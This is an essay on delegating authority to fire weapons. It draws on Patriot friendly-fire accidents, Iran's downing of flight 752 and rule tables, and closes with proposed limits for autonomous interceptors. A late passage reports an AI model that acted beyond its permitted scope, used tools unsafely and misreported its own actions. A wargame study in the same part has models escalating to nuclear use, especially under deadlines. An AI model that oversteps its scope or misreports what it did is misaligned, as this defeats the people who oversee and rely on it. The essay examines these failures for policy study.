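A Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair returning from Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors rather than a single cause. Several of them had to combine for the accident to happen.

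The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many kinds from around the world. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

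The battery signaled the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply to the encrypted signal, called Mode 4, would have prevented the engagement.

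The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor too. The codes would have made a difference only if the Tornado could still send Mode 1 replies despite the fault, and a complete loss of power would have stopped those replies.

The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, but this may measure a longer interval. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because its changing flight path would have led the computer to reclassify it. But the crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

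They also had little chance to check with anyone, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defense on their own authority. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within those rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. That account is accurate but omits the broad criteria, which the British board listed first.

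Most of the British board's recommendations were about things Britain could change. It made 12, including research into how the Tornado's IFF equipment could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and aircrews. The commander who reviewed the board's work added that every aircraft should pass an IFF check after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure. The recommendations in the published summary do not include new classification criteria for the Patriot. The board could only send its report to the Americans and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

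### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders improvised a safeguard that helped to cause the next accident. They wanted a chance to check again before any shot. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready.

U.S. Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarizes Central Command's findings, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command center, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident"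 that the missile was real. The Washington Post says the center then ordered a launch, but the findings quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* say it ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles were fired. Investigators said the soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but did not say how.

According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command center said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, all the conditions for firing were met, and the computer fired.

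Hawley also disagrees with Central Command about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook White's jet for a missile, but did not explain how a fighter could look like something much faster. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that came from neither a missile nor the jet. The Patriot missile, searching for this nonexistent target near the end of its flight, found the F/A-18. If so, a perfect IFF reply from White would not have helped, because the computer was not tracking his plane. Interference could also explain why two batteries gave matching results, since two radars of the same type can make the same mistake for the same reason. Hawley's account fits the known facts better, but he published it 14 years later and had a motive to show that his earlier warning was right.

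An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight. White's father said that the pilot saw the launch less than ten seconds before his plane was destroyed, which gave the officer very little time to realize that an order to prepare had become an order to fire. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

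### What the Army and Air Force changed

The Air Force controlled the Patriots' engagement authority and responded to White's death by withdrawing it entirely, even for self-defense. Each battery then needed specific permission for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can be obtained, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed the Patriots from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at them. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

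The other proposals aimed to keep the batteries useful. An Army briefing from 2003 recommended running them manually and making "every effort" to avoid units that operated alone (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)). The briefing acknowledged that exercises had already shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and improve the sharing of radar information. It also asked for software, displays and training that gave operators more control.

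Hawley doubts that more formal human control achieves much, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in on the rare occasions when it is wrong. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. The Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications but did not lengthen their training much, and he reports that similar mistakes continued in tests. He still accepts automatic operation against a mass missile attack, because a crew that had to approve every shot would be overwhelmed.

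### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq where American troops were stationed, and its air defenses prepared for American retaliation. A few hours later, an air-defense unit of the Revolutionary Guards near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the plane down.

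The final report by Iran's civil accident investigators, published in March 2021, said the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar with north, which threw its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like a target approaching Tehran. The operator tried to report it to his coordination center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without an answer. The rules required an operator to hold fire if he could not reach the center and had no order. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said soon after the shootdown that the man had taken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

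Other findings on authorization differ:

- An Ontario court ruled in May 2021 that the attack was, on the balance of probabilities, intentional. Iran did not defend the case.
- A Canadian government forensic team reported a month later that it had found no evidence of premeditation. It blamed senior Iranian officials as well as the crew, among other things for leaving the airspace open to airliners during the alert.
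- An Iranian military court convicted the unit's commander in 2023 of firing without permission, along with nine other people. Many of the victims' families rejected the proceedings.

An operator can fire deliberately at a misidentified target, so an intentional launch does not show that anyone knew the aircraft was an airliner. The misaligned radar and lost message could plausibly explain the mistake. But Iran had an obvious interest in an account that blamed one small crew, and the Canadian team had no independent access to that crew or its equipment. The claim that nobody higher up gave an order therefore rests mainly on Iran's word.

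### Where each error entered

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Flight 752, by Iran's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and identification | The aircraft's IFF failed without warning | Radar interference, or a jet taken for a missile | Radar bearings were wrong by over 100 degrees |
| Rule | Classification criteria were too broad | Automatic mode turned readiness into a launch | Correctly required the operator to hold fire |
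| Operator | Trusted the classification and fired within the rules | Meant only to prepare | Broke the rule |
| Link | Battery had no direct line to headquarters | Worked, but spread the error and carried an unclear order | Message never reached the center |

Sensors or identification equipment misled the crews in all three cases, but other changes could also have prevented the shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed a bad rule, so tighter criteria could have saved the aircraft even with its transponder dead. In Iran the rule was sound, and following it would have prevented the shootdown. In White's case, a clear display of the firing mode or a different word for "prepare" might have stopped the launch, even though both batteries had falsely identified a missile.

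White was shot down even though the communications link was working, because the people at both ends shared the same mistake. In the other two cases a broken link was dangerous, and the rules for operating without one differed. The Iranian operator was supposed to hold fire if he heard nothing, while the isolated Patriot crew in Kuwait could fire in self-defense without asking. Perimeter's designers went further and made the loss of communication one of the conditions for launching.

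## What the cases share, and what they suggest for limits on autonomous military action

The cases differ widely in who could use force, on what condition and against what. The first table sets them side by side.

| Case | Holder | Unlocking condition | Permitted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear air defense, from 1956 | Air-defense officers | Hostile air attack | Attacking aircraft over the US and its coastal zones |
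| US nuclear commanders, 1959–1968 | A few senior commanders | An attack, with no time or no means to ask | The attackers; the Soviet Union only after a nuclear attack on the US |
| Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba, 1962 | Moscow | A direct order | Whatever Moscow named |
| Soviet antiaircraft missiles in Cuba, 1962 | General Pliyev | A direct attack | Attacking aircraft |
| September 11 orders | Bush and Cheney | Changed as officers relayed it | Hijacked or unresponsive aircraft |
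| US airliner rules, since 2001 | Generals, later regional officers too | A threat to the ground that nothing else can stop | The threatening aircraft |
| German law, 2005–2006 | Defense minister | Intent to kill with the plane, and no other remedy | That plane |
| Colombia, 2003 | Head of the air force | Pilot disobeys orders and warning shots | Suspected drug flights |
| Brazil, 2004 | Head of the air force | Pilot disobeys orders and warning shots | Suspected drug flights |
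| NORAD, 2023 | General VanHerck | Hostile act or intent | The hostile aircraft or object |
| Texas lasers, 2026 | Border officers and soldiers | A drone they judge to be a threat | Drones |
| Perimeter, from 1985 | Equipment, perhaps with duty officers | Nuclear explosions and a dead link, after activation | Targets set in advance |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Crews, or the computer in automatic mode | A track classified as a threat | Missiles and hostile aircraft |
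| Iranian battery, 2020 | Coordination center | An order from the center | Hostile aircraft and missiles |

The second table shows what checked the holder, and what happened.

| Case | Duty to consult | Lapse | Reporting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear air defense | None if time was short | None known | Not public | Never used |
| US nuclear commanders | Every effort before retaliation | When contact returned | Not public | Never used, but may have spread to lower ranks |
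| Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba | Always | No standing authority | Cables to Moscow | Pliyev obeyed; no invasion tested him |
| Soviet antiaircraft missiles | Deputies had to ask Pliyev | None until Moscow stepped in | Report left out the broken order | Deputies fired anyway; one pilot died |
| September 11 orders | President's approval | None stated | Cheney wrongly believed pilots had fired | NORAD officers held the order back |
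| US airliner rules | If there is time | Open-ended | Not public | No known shootdown; many false alarms |
| German law | Interior minister | Court voided it | Cabinet, afterward | No shootdown |
| Colombia | Separate approval for warning and lethal fire | Mission ends if monitors lose contact | Recordings and yearly inspection | 18 aircraft destroyed in the first year; one pilot died |
| Brazil | Separate approval for warning and lethal fire | After each burst | Pilot reports each burst | No known lethal fire by February 2006 |
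| NORAD, 2023 | President, if the object was not hostile | None stated | Public briefings | VanHerck kept to his limit; Biden and Trudeau ordered three probable balloons destroyed |
| Texas lasers | FAA, in a disputed form | Not public | Senators demanded answers | Fired at a probable party balloon and a friendly drone |
| Perimeter | None possible | Unclear | None possible | Never fired in war |
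| Patriot batteries | None in self-defense | Air Force withdrew it after the second accident | Military inquiries | Nine missiles engaged; three friendly airmen died |
| Iranian battery | Always | No standing authority | Iran denied the shootdown for three days | 176 people died |

### Limits on target and place

Limits on what a holder of advance authority may hit, and where, seem to work better than limits that depend on his judgment. The tables include six cases in which a shot broke a rule or was aimed at the wrong target: the U-2 over Cuba, the Tornado, the F/A-18, flight 752, the balloon at El Paso and the drone at Fort Hancock. As far as anyone knows, none of the shooters fired outside the area he was defending.

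But air-defense missiles have a limited range, which enforced much of the restriction on where they could be used. The most important geographical limits were never tested, so nobody knows whether an American general losing a battle in Germany would have refrained from striking Soviet territory.

Limits on what could be fired at worked much less well, because a person or a computer still has to identify the target. In at least four of the six cases, the shooter misidentified it. A Patriot battery, for example, was allowed to fire at incoming missiles, and its computer mistook a descending Tornado jet for one. Grechko, in Cuba, knew what he was shooting at but ignored the condition on his authority to fire.

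The limits that held best were enforced by something other than the judgment of the person holding the authority. The missile battalion sent to Florida could not fire nuclear warheads because it had none. Colombia could not easily continue a mission after the Americans withdrew their surveillance plane. VanHerck is a partial counterexample, since he kept to a limit that rested on his own reading of hostile intent. But he had plenty of time and a working line to the president, and advance authority is meant for situations where time is short or the president can't be reached.

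### Lost communications as a condition

A rule can let a commander act without asking permission when contact with superiors is lost, or it can count the loss of contact as evidence that an attack has happened. The second use is dangerous because ordinary faults also cut off contact.

The size of the problem depends on how often the link fails. The odds of an attack after a silence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance of silence if there is an attack and divided by the chance of silence if there is none. As an invented example, suppose the odds of an attack on a given day are one to a million and an attack always cuts the link. If faults cut the link on one day in 1,000, a silent day raises the odds to one to 1,000. If faults cut it every day, as Ellsberg recalled of the Pacific, silence doesn't change the odds.

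A rule can instead require the operation to stop when communication fails, as Colombia's did when the monitors lost contact. This works well against drug planes, because missing one does little harm, but an enemy army could shut down the defenses by jamming the radio. For a weapon that reaches another country's territory, it seems right that losing contact should not authorize anything. A battery defending a ship can reasonably be allowed to fire without asking when contact is lost, as long as there is evidence of an attack besides the lost contact itself.

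### Written steps and outside review

Crews in Peru skipped written steps before the missionary plane was shot down in 2001, and monitors in Colombia found crews misapplying a much stricter checklist. Crews can therefore depart from a procedure even when it is written down step by step. But the evidence is uneven, because monitors in Colombia were looking for breaches and recorded them, while there is almost no public record for the American rules on shooting down airliners. Without outside review, it is hard to tell whether a unit is still following its procedures.

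Governments have also loosened the steps openly, by changing the rules. Brazil's 2025 decree let officials treat warnings as having been given, and the Pentagon's latest counter-drone guidance left out detailed criteria for firing. But Johnson's officials tightened the nuclear instructions in 1968 without any outside pressure, so internal review can work. That change took at least four years, and the old instructions stayed in force throughout.

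A review's requirements matter as much as who carries it out. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 on approving counter-drone equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, but the article mentions no such duty for approvals. An official who must justify only refusals has a reason to approve, though the memo does not change the rules on firing, and some of the delays it aims to remove were probably pointless.

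### Permission or trigger

A leader who may be out of reach has to choose between giving someone permission in advance and setting up an automatic trigger. A person with permission may recognize a false alarm, but may also stretch that authority, as Grechko did, or withhold it, as NORAD's officers did on September 11. Their caution did no harm only because United 93 had already crashed.

A trigger gives the same response whoever is on duty, which can make a threat more believable. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility because people have less control over them. The enemy has to know about the trigger for this to work, so Perimeter could not deter the United States while the Soviet Union kept it secret.

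A trigger that acts consistently also repeats its mistakes. For example, 100 batteries might each meet a friendly aircraft making an unusual descent. If each battery has its own crew, and each crew independently has a one-in-100 chance of firing wrongly, the average is one wrong shot, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If all the batteries instead run the same software, with a one-in-100 chance that it mistakes this descent for a missile's, the average is still one, but there is a one-in-100 chance that all 100 fire wrongly.

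Real crews share training and displays, so their errors are not fully independent. Software also has an advantage after the first accident, because engineers can correct every copy if commanders can stop the other batteries from firing in the meantime. Commanders tried something like this after the Tornado was shot down, but the hurried fix helped cause the loss of the F/A-18.

Human approval and automatic rules can work together, as they did in Colombia, where a person approved every shot but the mission ended automatically if contact was lost. An automatic rule that stops an operation does far less harm when triggered by mistake than one that starts an attack.

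### A machine as the holder

A fire-control computer that shoots whenever a track meets its criteria has an automatic trigger, even if its authority to shoot is written down as a permission. Adding a second sensor narrows the conditions for shooting but leaves the trigger automatic.

Language models are a harder case because they work from instructions in ordinary words and can decline a task for reasons no programmer listed, which looks more like discretion. But a commander cannot inspect the rule behind a refusal, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw. A court-martial cannot deter a model, so someone else has to be held responsible for what it does.

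There is recent evidence on how well such models stay within what they are permitted to do. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

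Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carries the *Journal*'s own story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, a problem OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It was also not always honest about which actions it had taken.

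If a holder exceeds its scope and then misreports what it did, both the limit and the check on the limit fail. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. An officer given advance permission can fail in the same two ways, by exceeding it or by failing to act on it when he should. The model was for ChatGPT and coding, not weapons, and Jain apparently gave no failure rate, so the episode is little help in estimating how often a military system would overstep. But it shows that a leading developer could not eliminate the problem before its planned release date.

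Kenneth Payne's study at King's College London comes closer to military decisions. He had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the player whose choice was replaced was told that this was an accident.

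Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to the accident rule in his main text but describes them as the model's own choices in his footnotes. No model picked any of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing.

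Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in about one in six of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Lack of time is the usual reason for granting advance authority, so a model that seems restrained in tests without time pressure might behave quite differently when it has authority to act.

There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may account for part of the change. Nobody could die in the game, and a model playing a ruthless leader there may not act the same way elsewhere. All the players were models, so there is no human rate for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts. Newer models have since replaced all three. The percentages are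 therefore a poor forecast of what models would do in a real crisis, but the deadline effect is a good reason to test any such system under time pressure.

### The 1964 rule rewritten for an interceptor

In Bundy's summary, the 1964 instructions had two tiers. A commander who was short of time could take defensive shots in the air or at sea without calling the president, but had to call before using anything heavier. The same two tiers can be written into the rules for a machine, such as a hypothetical battery of conventional missiles that protects a port against drones and cruise missiles.

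In the lower tier, the battery asks an operator as soon as it detects a threat, and a refusal always binds it. It may fire without an answer only when the time left is shorter than the time a person needs to reply. If *D* is the distance to the port, *v* the speed of the incoming object, *f* the interceptor's flight time and *a* the time an answer takes, the condition is

*D*/*v* − *f* < *a*.

Suppose an incoming object is 15 kilometers away, the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, and an operator needs 60 seconds to answer. A drone flying at 50 meters a second would arrive in 300 seconds. That leaves 280 seconds for the operator to answer, so the battery must wait. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second would arrive in 60 seconds, which leaves only 40, so the battery may fire without an answer. If better displays cut the operator's time to 30 seconds, the battery would have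 to wait for an answer about the cruise missile too.

The upper tier contains targets that might have people aboard and anything outside the defended area, including the missile's launch site. The battery may never fire at these without a person's order, however long it goes without contact.

| The 1964 rule | Limit on the interceptor | What still needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The president names the commander | A named officer switches the battery on | Whether the danger justifies switching it on |
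| An attack is imminent | Two different kinds of sensor show an object on course for the port | How much agreement is enough |
| Delay would make defense impossible | The time calculation above | How long a careful answer really takes |
| Only military targets in the air or at sea | Only objects without people aboard, inside a fixed area | Whether anyone might be aboard |
| Every effort to reach the president before retaliation | No retaliation by the machine | The whole decision |
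| Authority ends when contact returns | Authority ends after a set time or number of shots | Whether to renew it |

The battery would also send a log of every shot, and of every occasion when it held fire, to someone outside the unit.

The time rule relies on subtraction instead of a commander's sense of urgency, so an inspector can check the decision afterward. The rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's operators had about a minute and the rule might well have allowed the shot. The plane would have survived only if they had recognized that it had a crew. A camera might have helped them avoid the error.

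A cap on shots limits repeated errors, since a faulty battery could destroy only a few aircraft before a person looked at what it was doing. In a mass attack, however, the battery could reach its cap and let the next drone through. Where to set the cap depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby and what the port is worth, so no calculation settles it.

Some of Bundy's language does not work for machines. Making "every effort" to reach the president takes a person time, which gives him a chance to reconsider. A machine could place a thousand calls in a few seconds, so the requirement would not create that delay. It would also be hard for a machine to distinguish a "major assault" from a border clash. Shooting down a neighbor's stray surveillance drone might be an escalatory action, meaning one likely to widen a conflict or make it more violent, even though nobody was aboard. The officer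 who switches the battery on therefore needs to know the political situation as well as what the radar shows.

Limiting a weapon to a fixed area also does not protect civilians inside that area. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports on a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then picked the specific target, probably the propane tanks.

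### The rules in force

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or get further instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast or very large attacks are exempt from this approval, so the imaginary battery at the port might not need it.

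The directive's 2012 version also covered lost communications, and its rule was the opposite of Perimeter's. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft lost its link, it was not to choose new targets by itself.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a new policy on AI in national security. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

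CSIS wants the updated directive to change what counts as a weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability, once activated, to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Officials usually apply this to the drone or missile, although the software that assigns targets may make the important choice. The Patriot accidents support the proposal, since the trouble started in target classification and in the links between batteries. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter wording instead, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Both changes would help, because a wider definition would not restrain much if nobody applied it consistently.

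Meanwhile, military doctrine is moving toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports on targeting guidance the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the official meant current systems and the guidance describes later ones.

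In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize a similar command, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had not passed a final bill.

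The United States has a separate, firmer principle for nuclear weapons. The defense act for fiscal 2025 sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hoffman's version of Perimeter, with duty officers in a bunker, might meet that requirement, but Korobushin's would not. The act also provides modest outside review by requiring yearly reports to Congress through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

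In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides no way to verify compliance, and it leaves open whether a leader keeps control if he activates an automatic system in advance. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The principle in the defense act remains in place because it does not depend on that memorandum.

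There is no comparable agreement on conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that international talks have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. But states at the UN talks agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, according to Outlook India, and a conference in Geneva in November was to consider next steps.

### Objections

There are only fourteen cases, most come from two countries, and several involve authority that nobody ever used, so they cannot support a failure rate or a claim that geographic limits work 90 percent of the time. Individual cases can still show that a failure is possible and how it happens. One accident shows that an order to get ready can launch a missile when the battery is in automatic mode, and a designer can remove that fault without knowing how common it is.

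A critic could also say that military officers are poor models for software. Grechko was under pressure from officers who wanted to shoot, and the captain of B-59 was exhausted. A computer does not get tired or angry, and it will apply a numerical limit exactly as written. This is a fair point in favor of coded limits such as the time rule. But the Tornado was shot down because it was misclassified, and staying calm does not correct that kind of error. The objection is also weaker for language models. GPT-5.2 had no life to lose in Payne's games, yet it became far more violent as a deadline approached.

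Publishing the limits, however, lets an enemy plan around them. If a battery never fires at crewed aircraft without an order, an attacker might put a pilot in the lead plane or make a drone look like an airliner. Governments can remove part of that advantage by publishing the structure of a rule and keeping the numbers secret. Complete secrecy can also hide a breach, as it could have done with Eisenhower's instructions. An enemy can exploit a system without limits too, by learning what triggers it and trying to make it shoot at the wrong plane.

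The most serious objection is that waiting may lose the battle. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* for Congress at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. They found that a fast nuclear response could serve at least three purposes: restoring deterrence after an enemy strike, hitting enemy nuclear forces before they fire, and using American forces before an attack destroys them or their command system. They advised against giving up the option of a fast response, though they accepted that haste raises the risk of miscalculation.

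Their main recommendations were to prepare the president's advisers better, improve warning, and make forces and communications more likely to survive an attack. Each gives the president more time and leaves the decision with him. A president who knows that his submarines will survive has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning or to let a machine do it for him. The port has no similar way to gain time when only 40 seconds remain to stop a cruise missile, which is why the lower tier lets the battery fire.
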